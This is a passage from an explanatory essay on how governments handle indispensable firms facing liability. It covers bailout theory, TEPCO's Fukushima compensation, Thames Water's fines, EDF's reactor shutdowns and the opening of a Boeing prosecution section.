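The strongest theoretical argument that an expected rescue could raise care is that owners have less reason to invest in safety when something outside their control might ruin them before they see the benefit. A flood wall, for example, takes years to pay for itself. If the owners think a jump in fuel prices has a 5 percent chance of ruining them in any year, they have about a 60 percent chance of still owning the company in ten years. Ignoring any discount for the delay, an expected saving of 30 million in the tenth year is then worth 18 million to them. If the government promised to save the company from fuel prices, and from nothing else, the saving would be worth the full 30 million.

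*Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999) showed that if a central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe recession, the banks have more to gain from staying sound, and this outweighs the moral hazard.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, consider a rescue that protects careful and careless banks alike. In their model, one bank's failure can bring down another however well the second is run. Let *f* be the chance that the other bank fails, α the chance that its failure spreads, and δ the share of normal profits that the owners of a rescued bank keep. Taking the other bank's care as given, a higher chance of rescue makes a bank more careful if

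α*f* > δ.

A rescue policy increases a bank's care when the outside danger it removes is greater than the reward it gives owners for failing. If the other bank fails one time in five and its failure spreads half the time, the danger is 0.1. A policy that lets owners keep 5 percent of normal profits if their bank fails would then increase care, and one that lets them keep 30 percent would reduce it.

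Industrial accidents often fit this condition badly, because a company can't control a storm but can choose the height of its flood wall. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski allow for this by letting banks pay to reduce their exposure to other banks' failures, which they are less willing to do when they expect a rescue. Banks still take more care overall if the owners of rescued banks keep little and protection is expensive, but the result may reverse if protection is cheap. A promise to rescue a company from "natural disasters" could therefore lead it to skip cheap precautions, the ones it should be least likely to miss.

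In the example, the best arrangement would cover shocks the company cannot influence, pay for specified safety work, and let owners and lenders lose their money after an accident that care could have prevented. The government would have to tell these cases apart while the plant was failing, when it wants to keep the plant running whatever the cause. It can keep the plant running without sparing the owners only if it has a legal way to take the plant from them while it operates.

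These calculations matter most where the company decides how much care to take. A regulator that could check for the measure, and close the plant if it was missing, would get it from any of these owners. But if the public cannot do without the plant, the regulator can hardly threaten to close it and is left with fines, which the owners may not have to pay themselves. Lenders may not make up for a weak regulator either. In the model in Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance*, loan contracts add to public enforcement only once that enforcement has passed a minimum level, which is higher for larger amounts of pollution.

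## Accident compensation: TEPCO after Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) serves the Tokyo region, which accounts for about 30 percent of Japan's electricity demand. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. TEPCO soon owed far more than it could pay, which made it judgment-proof, but no other company could have taken over its power stations and grid in time, so the government kept it in business. TEPCO and the state have since published a series of rescue plans, from which readers can trace who has paid for the accident.

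### Unlimited liability with a promise of help

Under Japan's 1961 nuclear compensation law, the operator of a plant must pay without limit for nuclear damage the plant causes, whether or not the operator was careless. Many other countries cap the amount. The operator must also arrange cover in advance, usually through private insurers, but only up to 120 billion yen per site. If the damage exceeds that, the government must give the operator whatever help it considers necessary to protect victims and the nuclear industry.

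Officials explained at the time that, despite the unlimited liability, victims would not go short and compensation would not bankrupt an operator, according to *原子力損害賠償制度の見直しに係る検討課題について〔４〕*, a later review of the law by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. In its white paper of February 1961, the Commission admitted that the law's wording was somewhat vague compared with foreign laws under which the state always pays the shortfall, but added that the government would always help if the aims of the law required it.

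Fifty years before the accident, operators therefore already had a published reason to expect a rescue. It is much harder to show whether this affected TEPCO's flood defences, because managers who never seriously imagined a meltdown would not have considered who would pay for one.

The law excuses an operator if an "abnormally massive natural disaster" caused the damage. The government compared the 2011 earthquake and tsunami with earlier ones and decided that they were not beyond what people could have imagined, so TEPCO remained liable. This denied the company an exemption that would have cancelled its whole debt when it badly needed relief.

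### Why the government avoided bankruptcy

Ministers agreed on a framework of support on 13 May 2011, two months after the accident, and in August parliament passed the law that put it into effect. In July the government told parliament that it did not want a court-supervised bankruptcy because victims and the contractors working at the wrecked plant might not receive everything they were owed. Holders of about 5 trillion yen of TEPCO bonds had a legal right to be repaid first. It also said that a reorganisation plan would be extremely difficult to draw up, because nobody knew how many trillions of yen the compensation would come to.

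Later events support the second reason. In December 2013, the industry association JAIF put the expected total at about 4.9 trillion yen. By January 2026 it was 13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), an automated summary of a company notice. If a court had divided up TEPCO's assets in 2012 based on the early estimates, later claimants could have found little left.

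The first reason, the priority of the bonds, is weaker. It explains why victims could not rely on TEPCO's assets, but the state was about to supply the money anyway, and it could have paid the victims itself while still letting a court impose losses on investors. The commission reports that critics similarly objected to shareholders and creditors keeping their positions while taxpayers contributed. Bondholders would probably have recovered most of their money even in a bankruptcy, because they ranked first. If so, the investors who gained most from the rescue were the shareholders and any banks whose loans ranked below the bonds. The commission also warned that a bankruptcy could disrupt the clean-up and the electricity supply, which is a better reason for caution.

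### How the compensation body pays

The August 2011 law created a state-backed body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). JAERO, a Japanese organisation that publishes information on nuclear power, outlines how the money moves:

1. TEPCO and the NDF write a business plan together. It has to include the expected compensation, cost cuts, requests to lenders and shareholders, and measures that hold management responsible.
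2. The government approves the plan and gives the NDF special government bonds.
3. The NDF exchanges the bonds for cash as TEPCO needs it, and TEPCO pays the victims.
4. Every nuclear operator pays the NDF a general levy. TEPCO pays this and a special levy as well.
5. The NDF pays the money back to the treasury.

Companies that had no part in the accident therefore repay some of its cost. The commission describes this as mutual aid, because those companies could draw on the same scheme after an accident of their own. Some of the levy probably reaches their customers, because a charge on all nuclear operators is easier to pass on than a fine on one, although sellers without nuclear plants have been free to compete for every customer since Japan fully opened its retail electricity market in 2016.

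TEPCO is supposed to find about 500 billion yen a year for compensation and dismantling the plant. The Japan News' *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026) puts the total cost of the accident at about 23 trillion yen and TEPCO's share at about 17 trillion. At that rate, TEPCO would need about 34 years to cover its share. Other utilities and the state bear most of the remaining 6 trillion or so.

TEPCO has fallen short of the target, averaging 426.7 billion yen a year between 2017 and 2024, according to the fifth and latest rescue plan, NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026). For the coming years, the plan assumes an annual general levy of 67.6 billion, a special levy of 100 billion and 260 billion set aside for dismantling. The total of about 428 billion is still well short of the target, though the special levy can rise in a good year.

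The state has paid out money much faster than it can recover it. By April 2026 TEPCO had received 11.48 trillion yen from the NDF, according to Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Disbursement from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Returning that sum through TEPCO's two levies alone would take 68 years. Levies on other utilities and a sale of TEPCO shares are meant to shorten that period.

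The NDF owns those shares because in 2012 it put 1 trillion yen of capital into TEPCO in return for control. The NDF has more than half of the votes and could raise its share above two-thirds by converting other stock it holds. TEPCO needs the NDF's consent for any major reorganisation. The state hopes to sell the shares one day at a profit of 4 trillion yen to cover the cost of decontaminating land around the plant. NDF and TEPCO calculate that this would take yearly profits of about 450 billion yen. TEPCO forecasts 299.8 billion yen for the year to March 2035, and according to the plan there is no visible path to the 4 trillion yen profit on the shares.

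Nobody knows the final cost of dismantling the plant. The NDF and TEPCO put the costs already spent or foreseen at 5.4 trillion yen. The official estimate is 8 trillion, which The Japan News expects the work to exceed. The 5.4 trillion includes a loss of 903 billion that TEPCO booked in 2025 for preparing to remove melted fuel. The preparations will take 12 to 15 years, so the removal will start in 2037 at the earliest. The plan also lets TEPCO apply to the NDF for more aid if the work runs into serious trouble. This weakens cost control, but without the aid the cleanup might never be finished.

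### Who lost what

TEPCO's shareholders have gone without dividends and lost control of the company, but they kept their shares. The listed shares had a market value of about 1.1 trillion yen in April 2026. Bankruptcy would very probably have left the shareholders with nothing.

Lenders did better. The government asked TEPCO to seek their cooperation, and the commission's main example of that cooperation is that they made less use of privately placed bonds, a form of lending that gave them first claim on the company's assets. None of its examples is a write-off of debt. Lenders who saw this have little reason to charge a careless utility higher interest.

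The executives' losses depended on the courts. In 2019, in the only criminal case over the accident, the Tokyo District Court acquitted former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and two other executives, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, of negligence. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in 2023, as The Standard reported in *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court finalized the other two men's acquittals in March 2025.

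Shareholders also sued four former executives, including Katsumata, and in 2022 a court ordered them to pay 13 trillion yen in damages. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. The damages would have gone to TEPCO, and four people could never have paid 13 trillion yen. But the award could have ruined them, which might have influenced managers elsewhere. The 2025 ruling gives managers less reason to fear being held liable for ignoring an uncertain warning.

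TEPCO was liable even if it was not at fault, so it kept losing to evacuees in court. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine group lawsuits, which left in place high court rulings that TEPCO had to pay and the government did not. The awards were small. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people, less than a million yen each on average, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*. Following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, the Osaka court found that the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its regulatory powers. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that the Sendai High Court ruled against TEPCO in October in a case from the town of Namie, and that more than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May.

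The rescue therefore did not reduce what TEPCO owed its victims. It gave the company decades to pay, moved part of the bill to other utilities and the state, and protected lenders almost completely. The debt still strains TEPCO's finances. In the year to March 2026 it made an ordinary profit of 417.3 billion yen but a net loss of 454.2 billion, mostly because of the charge for removing fuel (Quartr, *Tokyo Electric Power Company (9501) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, 2026). That strain may not make the company safer, since firms short of cash tend to neglect precautions. NDF and TEPCO list safety work among the things for which the company must never run out of money, but its free cash flow has been negative every year since 2018.

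### The ban on restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's best hope of paying its debts is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan coast and the largest nuclear plant in the world. In 2020 an employee entered its control room using a colleague's identity card, and TEPCO had also left broken intruder detectors without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan set up after the accident, banned the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made operation impossible. The authority lifted the ban in December 2023.

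TEPCO estimates that each restarted reactor would add about 100 billion yen a year to its profits. If two reactors would otherwise have run throughout the 32-month ban, the ban cost TEPCO about 530 billion yen, more than a year of its accident payments. The real cost must have been lower, because TEPCO had not finished the plant's safety work and needed local acceptance before restarting it. Even so, few fines come close to this cost, and TEPCO bore it while the state was its largest shareholder.

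Although TEPCO as a whole was indispensable, the regulator could be strict about Kashiwazaki-Kariwa partly because the plant had been idle since 2012. The ban deprived TEPCO of future income without cutting off anyone's electricity.

Reactor No. 6 restarted on 21 January 2026 and ran for five hours before an alarm led TEPCO to shut it down, according to Japan Today's *Struggling TEPCO looks to expand alliances to secure growth capital*. It went back online in February and began commercial operation on 16 April, nearly two months late, after the regulator completed its final checks, as The Straits Times reported in *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. No. 7 cannot restart until TEPCO finishes a facility to protect it against terrorist attack. Forecasts in January put the restart around 2030, but in November TEPCO announced a further delay of more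 than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). The rule requiring this facility is still costing TEPCO 100 billion yen a year, and the regulator has not waived it.

The government has strong reasons to want both reactors running. When No. 6 restarted, its chief cabinet secretary cited electricity supply, prices and low-carbon power, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant*. The state also stands to gain as an owner and creditor. NDF and TEPCO value the company at 17 times its yearly profit when they calculate what the shares must be worth. At that ratio, one reactor's 100 billion yen a year would add 1.7 trillion yen to TEPCO's value if all of it became profit. A safety shutdown would therefore reduce the state's chance of getting its money back.

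The regulator is legally separate from the ministry that wants the restart, and so far it seems to have resisted any pressure. A second ban would be harder to impose. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the plant now helps Japan meet heavy demand during a global oil crisis. Stopping it would now cut the Tokyo area's power supply by 1.36 gigawatts, whereas in 2021 it would not have cut supply at all.

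TEPCO's ownership may change again. The company is considering a holding company for its non-nuclear businesses in which outside firms could own more than half, as Jiji Press reported in *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). The government might receive a "golden share", which would let it veto major decisions such as asset sales. Those businesses earn much of the money that pays for the accident, and their new owners would want dividends and investment. NDF and TEPCO insist that any partnership must continue to provide money and staff for Fukushima. If the final contracts define that obligation loosely, the company that owes the compensation could have fewer assets to pay it from, and the state would have to cover more of the cost.

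## Fines and shutdown orders: Thames Water and EDF

When Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2021, nobody lost electricity, because the plant was already idle. Regulators face a harder choice when people are using the service. They can fine the firm and leave it running, or order it to stop part of its work. Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, relied mostly on fines against Thames Water, a private regional monopoly with about 16 million customers in and around London. France's nuclear regulator ordered Électricité de France (EDF) to shut down reactors. EDF runs all of the country's nuclear plants and was mostly, then wholly, owned by the state.

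### A record fine, mostly unpaid

On 28 May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames Water £122.7 million, its largest penalty ever. It imposed £104.5 million of this for failures at sewage works and in the sewer network. The other £18.2 million was for dividends of £37.5 million in October 2023 and £131.3 million in March 2024, which Ofwat called "undeserved", according to BBC News' *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*.

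By then the owners had little left to lose. An MP recalled in a Commons debate (Westminster Brief, *Future of Thames Water*) that the largest shareholders had written their stakes down to zero in 2024 and withdrawn their directors. A fine would therefore reduce what lenders might recover or the money for repairs. Thames Water promised in its *Investigations update* (2025) that customers' bills would not fund the penalties. But the order accompanying the larger fine also required the company to plan repairs, and Thames Water said its price settlement did not fully fund them.

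Thames Water was due to pay by 20 August 2025 but asked for more time, citing its finances. Ofwat (2025) agreed to take 20 percent, or £24.5 million, by the end of September, and the company paid it. The other £98.2 million is due on the earliest of three dates: 30 days after a restructuring that improves the company's cash position, 30 days after it leaves special administration (a court-supervised rescue procedure), or 31 March 2030. Ofwat said the plan still held the company to account. The Independent reported that River Action, a campaign group, called the plan a "sweetheart deal".

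Delaying a fine reduces its value unless the company pays interest on it. Thames Water was borrowing emergency money at 9.7 percent. At that rate, £98.2 million paid in March 2030 was worth about £64 million in August 2025. If Ofwat charges no interest and the company waits until the last date, the whole £122.7 million penalty is worth about £89 million.

Thames Water could have paid if the fine had ranked above its other bills. In the six months to September 2025 it paid £338 million in interest, £133 million more than a year earlier, according to the MP in the Commons debate. The increase alone would have covered the fine. But the lenders could stop the funding that kept the company going, and Ofwat had no comparable threat.

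### How near-insolvency became an argument against fines

In June 2025 the American investment firm KKR abandoned its bid for Thames Water. This left the senior lenders, who held £13 billion of Thames Water's debt, as the only obvious private rescuers. They offered £5 billion of new money and said they would write off several billion of the existing debt, according to Young (2025), in *Thames Water bondholders demand leniency on pollution as a rescue condition*. In return they wanted looser pollution targets and relief from fines that the company put at £900 million over five years.

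The lenders also wanted leniency from the Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law separately from Ofwat. The Guardian reported that they asked ministers to make the agency put "environmental betterment over punitive enforcement", partly to reduce the risk of private prosecutions by campaigners. According to Financial Times reporting relayed in Morning Star's *Thames Water creditors pushing for protection from fines, reports say*, the lenders wrote of a "deep-rooted environmental non-compliance gap" and also wanted the authorities to cancel existing fines, including the £104.5 million fine.

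They argued that the pipes and sewage works were in such poor condition that even a well-run company would break the law for years while repairing them. Fines during those years would take money from the repairs, causing more breaches and more fines. Investors would expect this and invest less, or nothing.

Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee accepts much of this diagnosis, and its *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026) calls this cycle a "doom loop". The Independent Water Commission, a review led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, had suggested that such a company might need relief from fines to improve. The committee disagreed, because the public would see relief as a reward for failure.

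The lenders are right about the cash, but that leaves open who should bear the fines. Expected fines lower the company's value, and the lenders could absorb that loss by writing off more debt. Their offers suggest they had some room to do so. In early 2026 they proposed to write off 30 percent of what they were owed, and by the end of the year 40 percent, or £6.4 billion. The increase of about £1.6 billion is well above the £900 million of fines.

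The comparison slightly overstates the lenders' room to absorb the fines, because writing off debt does not produce cash directly. At 6 percent interest, cutting debt by £1.6 billion saves about £96 million a year, while the fines would average £180 million. In their later offer, the lenders also still asked for penalties to be waived. Even so, what they presented in 2025 as a limit on the company's finances was partly a limit on how much they were then willing to lose.

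### Fines for the past and fines for the future

City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal* reported that by early 2026 the lenders' consortium, London & Valley Water, had given way on existing fines and was promising that Thames Water would pay all those outstanding. The consortium still wanted relief from future fines, which matter more for the company's conduct because a fine can't prevent a breach that has already happened.

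The same article, citing the Financial Times, said Ofwat was preparing to accept "undertakings" in place of new fines until 2030. Thames Water would spend the money on fixing each breach instead of paying it to the Treasury. The Environment Agency could still fine the company and take it to court, but Ofwat would suspend or rewrite several performance targets.

Companies that are not failing can also exchange fines for repairs. In 2018, when Thames Water was not close to collapse, Ofwat reduced a penalty over leaks to £1 because the company offered commitments worth £120 million. Yorkshire Water and Northumbrian Water agreed packages of £40 million and £15.7 million instead of fines (Katz, 2025, *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025*). Ofwat's chief executive said that Ofwat fined Thames Water in 2025 after the company failed to offer an acceptable package, Teddington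 Nub News reported.

Those deals covered breaches that had already happened, whereas the proposed one would cover breaches before they happen. Suppose the law requires a repair that costs 10 million. If the company skips it, is caught and only has to do the repair then, it has paid nothing extra and has delayed the expense. An undertaking deters breaches only if it requires more of the company than the law already did, and Ofwat would have to negotiate the extra amount each time with a company short of money.

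But fines had not worked well either. By the government's own account, Thames Water underperformed for 15 years even though Ofwat could fine it. New owners also can't avoid breaches caused by pipes that will take a decade to replace, so fining them for those breaches has no deterrent effect. However, only the company knows which breaches it could have avoided, and it has a strong incentive to say that it could have avoided none.

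### The threat of special administration

If the lenders' terms were unacceptable, the government could ask the High Court to put Thames Water into special administration. An administrator would run the service while restructuring the company and finding a buyer. Lenders fear this because they might recover less than under their own plan, so the threat should push them to offer better terms.

The government had its own reasons to avoid special administration. In January 2026, a minister told the Commons that he would not hesitate to use it if Thames Water became insolvent, but accepted that it was "not a cost-free option" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials had already chosen FTI Consulting as an adviser. In July, Armstrong (2026) put the possible cost to taxpayers at £2 billion in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*.

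The lenders could also largely decide when the government could use the threat. The EFRA Committee found the law so vague that an application based on poor performance alone would risk a legal battle, so insolvency was the only credible trigger. Thames Water's chairman, Sir Adrian Montague, had told MPs that the company was in default and that its creditors kept it alive by "drip-feeding liquidity" (EFRA Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). As long as the creditors kept lending, the government could not easily step in. In autumn 2026 they agreed to lend another £2.4 billion, enough to last until autumn 2027.

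*Burnham urges officials to come up with more radical options*, a British newspaper report reposted anonymously by Formosa Deportiva, describes government lawyers worrying about the same obstacle. The report, which relies on unnamed sources, also mentions an unusual idea: the government would cancel about £100 million of unpaid fines in return for a stake in Thames Water, and the stake would grow whenever the company incurred another fine. This would answer the doom-loop argument by punishing the owners without taking cash from repairs. But as the state's stake grew, the state would be imposing more of each new fine on itself.

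Some of Ofwat's other sanctions needed no cash either. Because Thames Water lost its investment-grade credit rating, it cannot pay a dividend without Ofwat's approval. The government has also banned more than £4 million of bonuses for executives across the water industry. A company cannot use insolvency as an argument against sanctions like these, though a ban on dividends has little effect on shareholders who have already lost everything.

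### Where Thames Water stood in late 2026

In June 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, objected to the lenders' plan in her *2026 Statement on Thames Water*. She thought it would make customers bear too much of the cost, delay essential investment and lower the performance standards Thames Water had to meet. She added that Ofwat, as the independent regulator, would decide. In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced laws to make public ownership of failing water companies easier, and the EFRA Committee urged the government to reject the lenders' offer.

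The lenders returned with what they called a final proposal, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government*. The plan includes £3.5 billion of equity, more than £6.5 billion of new debt and the larger write-off. It would give the government a golden share with a veto over major asset sales and foreign takeovers. The lenders also raised a ring-fenced fund for fixing the company's problems from £858 million to £1.47 billion, in return for a temporary waiver of some performance penalties.

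The earlier fund was slightly smaller than the £900 million of fines that Thames Water had predicted, and the new fund is more than 50% larger than the earlier one. If the two figures cover similar penalties and periods, the lenders are now offering to spend more on repairs than the company would have paid in fines. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much of the fund would pay for work that the company must do anyway.

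Ofwat expects to decide on the deal early in 2027. The government can veto it, according to LBC's *Profits fall and debts rise for Thames Water in heatwave-hit first*, but the campaign group We Own It says in *Our response to Defra's letter denying government can BLOCK deal* that the environment department denies having this power. Before Ofwat decides, creditors vote on 17 December on whether to postpone debts due in March 2027 by a year, and the High Court is to consider the result on 13 January. Thames Water's barrister told the court that special administration was the most likely consequence of a refusal, according to Parke's *Thames Water warns High Court it will 'most likely' plunge into administration*.

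In the six months to September 2026, the company invested a record £1.52 billion, and sewage spills fell by 18 percent on a like-for-like basis. But it had 77 supply failures in a very hot summer, compared with the 25 that would be normal for a whole year. Its debt reached £19.81 billion.

Thames Water is only partly a case of a soft budget constraint. Its shareholders have lost their money, and its senior lenders expect to lose 40 percent of theirs. The company has been treated leniently mainly over penalties. Nineteen months after the fine, at most a fifth of it had certainly reached the Treasury, and the regulator was negotiating over whether to impose new penalties.

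### The reactors that EDF had to stop

EDF's budget constraint was soft in the ordinary financial sense. The state owned about 85 percent of the company for years, then all of it from June 2023, and repeatedly supplied capital. The French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), nevertheless stopped reactors that the country needed.

In 2015 ASN announced that parts of the reactor vessel for a new plant at Flamanville contained too much carbon, which makes steel less resistant to cracking. Checks then found suspect steel in the steam generators of 18 of EDF's 58 working reactors. On 18 October 2016 ASN gave EDF three months to inspect five of these reactors, which meant shutting them down before their planned maintenance. Counting ordinary maintenance, about a third of the fleet was off for part of that autumn, as heating demand rose. EDF's nuclear output fell from 417 terawatt-hours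 (TWh) in 2015 to 384 in 2016, partly because of these shutdowns. At Fessenheim, irregularities in the manufacturing file of one steam generator kept a reactor shut until 2018.

A year later, ASN was equally strict about a flood risk. EDF had reported that an earthquake might breach a canal embankment beside its Tricastin plant, and in September 2017 ASN ordered the plant's four reactors to stop until EDF had strengthened the embankment. They restarted in December. The order reduced the danger immediately, which a fine would not have done.

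The largest shutdown was mostly EDF's own decision. In late 2021 a routine ten-year inspection at the Civaux plant found stress corrosion, a kind of cracking in metal that is under tension and in contact with a corrosive fluid. The cracks were in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. In December EDF shut down the other reactors of the same design, which meant that its four most powerful reactors were all off, and then examined others. In spring 2022 it had about 12 reactors off because of possible corrosion. By late August, 32 of its 56 reactors were off, many of them for maintenance that the pandemic had delayed.

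Russia had by then cut gas deliveries to Europe, and electricity cost several times its usual price. EDF's nuclear output fell by 82 TWh in 2022, to 279 TWh, its lowest since 1988. EDF had already sold much of the electricity it failed to produce, so it had to buy replacement power at these high prices. The company put the cost of the lost output at about 29 billion euros, or roughly 355 euros per megawatt-hour. It reported a net loss of 17.9 billion euros, and its net debt rose from 43 billion to 64.5 billion euros.

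### What the state paid

The French state had put 3 billion euros into a 4 billion share issue in 2017 and for several years took its dividends in new shares instead of cash. In 2022 it bought most of another issue of about 3.1 billion. It then bought out EDF's remaining investors at 12 euros a share, at a cost of some 9.7 billion, whereas Thames Water's shareholders got nothing. The buyout price was far below the 32 euros that small investors had paid when EDF floated in 2005, but about 50% above the market price just before the government announced its plans.

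The state had also caused part of the damage. To hold down household bills in 2022, it made EDF sell an extra 20 TWh to rival suppliers at a low regulated price. EDF said this cost it about 8 billion euros and demanded compensation from the state, its majority owner. Some of the state's support therefore replaced money that the state had taken. A figure for the rescue that counted only the share purchases would overstate the support by ignoring that money and understate it by leaving out other forms of support.

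EDF returned to profit in 2023 as output recovered, but its next projects depend on the state again. In March 2025 the government agreed in principle to provide a subsidised loan for at least half the construction cost of six new reactors, along with a guaranteed electricity price. In December 2025 EDF estimated that cost at 72.8 billion euros in 2020 prices and planned to make its final investment decision in 2026. On that estimate the state would lend at least 36 billion euros, more than ten times what it paid for new shares in 2022.

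### Why the French regulator could do it

One likely reason is ASN's legal position. A 2006 law made it independent of ministers and put it under five commissioners, who served non-renewable six-year terms. It could suspend a reactor that posed a serious and imminent danger without asking the government. But Ofwat is also independent, and Reynolds stressed that her letter was not an instruction. Independence protected ASN from being overruled, but it does not explain why ASN had an effective order available to it.

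The bigger difference is that EDF could stop some reactors and leave others running. France covered the gap with gas, imports and lower consumption, and in 2022 it imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980. Thames Water has hundreds of sewage works, but each serves its own area, and sewage would keep arriving if a regulator ordered one to close. The untreated sewage would go into a river, which is the harm the order was meant to prevent. EDF as a company was at least as indispensable as Thames Water, but most of its reactors could individually be spared.

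A shutdown order doesn't require a company to pay the regulator, but the lost revenue could still bankrupt a weak one. EDF survived 2022 because lenders expected the state to support it and kept lending. The soft budget constraint made it easier to stop the reactors, since nobody had to choose between running them with cracked pipes and letting the company fail. It also meant that the loss of 29 billion euros punished few people, because the state bore most of it as owner and the remaining shareholders received a premium. The closures made the public safer by taking suspect equipment out of use, which would have been true even if EDF's managers had cared nothing about the cost.

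Most of the closures also began with information from the industry. EDF found the corrosion and reported the embankment, and the manufacturer's records revealed the irregular parts, though only after ASN pressed for a review. A regulator with a few hundred inspectors could hardly have found a crack inside a pipe wall without the operator's measurements. A company that expected such a report to ruin it would have more reason not to look for defects. EDF did not face ruin, which may have made its managers more candid. But French rules required them to report anyway, and they knew ASN was willing to order a shutdown.

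### Pressure to keep running

ASN did give way in summer 2022, when rivers were too warm for plants to discharge cooling water within their normal limits. It temporarily relaxed the limits for five plants so that they could keep generating. This put electricity supply ahead of an environmental rule, much as the lenders wanted at Thames Water, although the waivers lasted weeks and concerned heat, not radioactivity.

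Politicians put pressure on the company too. In September 2022 the energy minister announced that EDF had committed to restarting all its closed reactors by the winter. Several were not restarted in time. EDF and ASN had by then agreed to inspect the fleet in stages, starting with the designs they thought most vulnerable, so other reactors ran for months or years before they were inspected. In March 2023 EDF reported a crack 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick at its Penly plant, near a weld that it had not regarded as a priority. ASN made EDF revise the inspection programme. There is no sign that ministers dictated the original order of inspections, but the Penly crack showed that the staged approach carried more risk than EDF or ASN had assumed.

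The Flamanville reactor is a less reassuring example. EDF had already installed the vessel when ASN disclosed the carbon problem, and replacing it would have meant dismantling much of a plant that was years late. In 2017 ASN accepted the vessel but required EDF to replace its lid by the end of 2024. In 2023, with the plant still unfinished, it allowed EDF to start up with the old lid and replace it at the first long maintenance stop. ASN gave technical reasons for both decisions, which may be correct. But one would also expect these decisions from a regulator overseeing a single large plant that had no substitute, where refusal would have cost billions.

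In 2025 the French government merged ASN with the separate institute that gave it technical advice. Parliament had rejected the idea in 2023, and many of the institute's staff opposed it because they feared the institute would lose the freedom to publish its own views. The government argued that a single body would make decisions faster as France built new reactors.

ASN warned in 2013 that the French grid needed spare capacity, because a fault in a standard design could force many reactors to close at once. The six planned reactors will share one design, and the state will own them all and lend at least half their cost. If France relies on them without keeping that spare capacity, a future regulator that finds a common fault could have the same legal powers as in 2016 but be able to close far fewer reactors without risking power shortages.

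## Criminal charges and contract bans: Boeing

A company cannot go to prison, so a court that convicts one usually imposes a fine and probation. The conviction can do far more financial damage than the sentence, because government departments may stop buying from the company and regulators may withdraw licences it needs to operate. Prosecutors who want to punish a few managers' conduct may therefore close a firm on which thousands of other people depend. American prosecutors often avoid this by settling with companies before trial, and they did so twice with Boeing, which makes airliners and is also one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers.

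### What prosecutors learned from Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most large American companies. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged it with obstructing justice for destroying documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting fraud. A jury convicted the firm in June. The fine was only $500,000, but American rules bar felons from auditing listed companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm was left.

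Andersen's fall is weak evidence that a criminal charge can destroy a company, though many lawyers drew that conclusion from it. Clients were leaving before the verdict, and an auditor depends on its reputation more than most businesses do. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff later looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. His result may understate the risk, since prosecutors are most likely to settle with the companies they think a conviction would destroy.

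Andersen's collapse also made it harder to prosecute KPMG, one of the four large audit firms that remained. In 2005 the Justice Department was investigating KPMG over illegal tax shelters, and a conviction might have left only three large firms. KPMG paid 456 million dollars under a deferred prosecution agreement and never stood trial.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but postpone the case, typically for about three years. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and if it keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors promise not to pursue the case, usually without filing a charge. Under either agreement, the company avoids a conviction if it complies. If it doesn't, prosecutors can go to court, but they face a commitment problem. Prosecutors who settled because a conviction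 would do too much damage will probably have the same reason to settle again after a breach.

### Boeing's first settlement

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots had not been trained to deal with it. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about how the software worked. This allowed Boeing to sell the aircraft without requiring simulator training, which saved the company $243.6 million by its own estimate.

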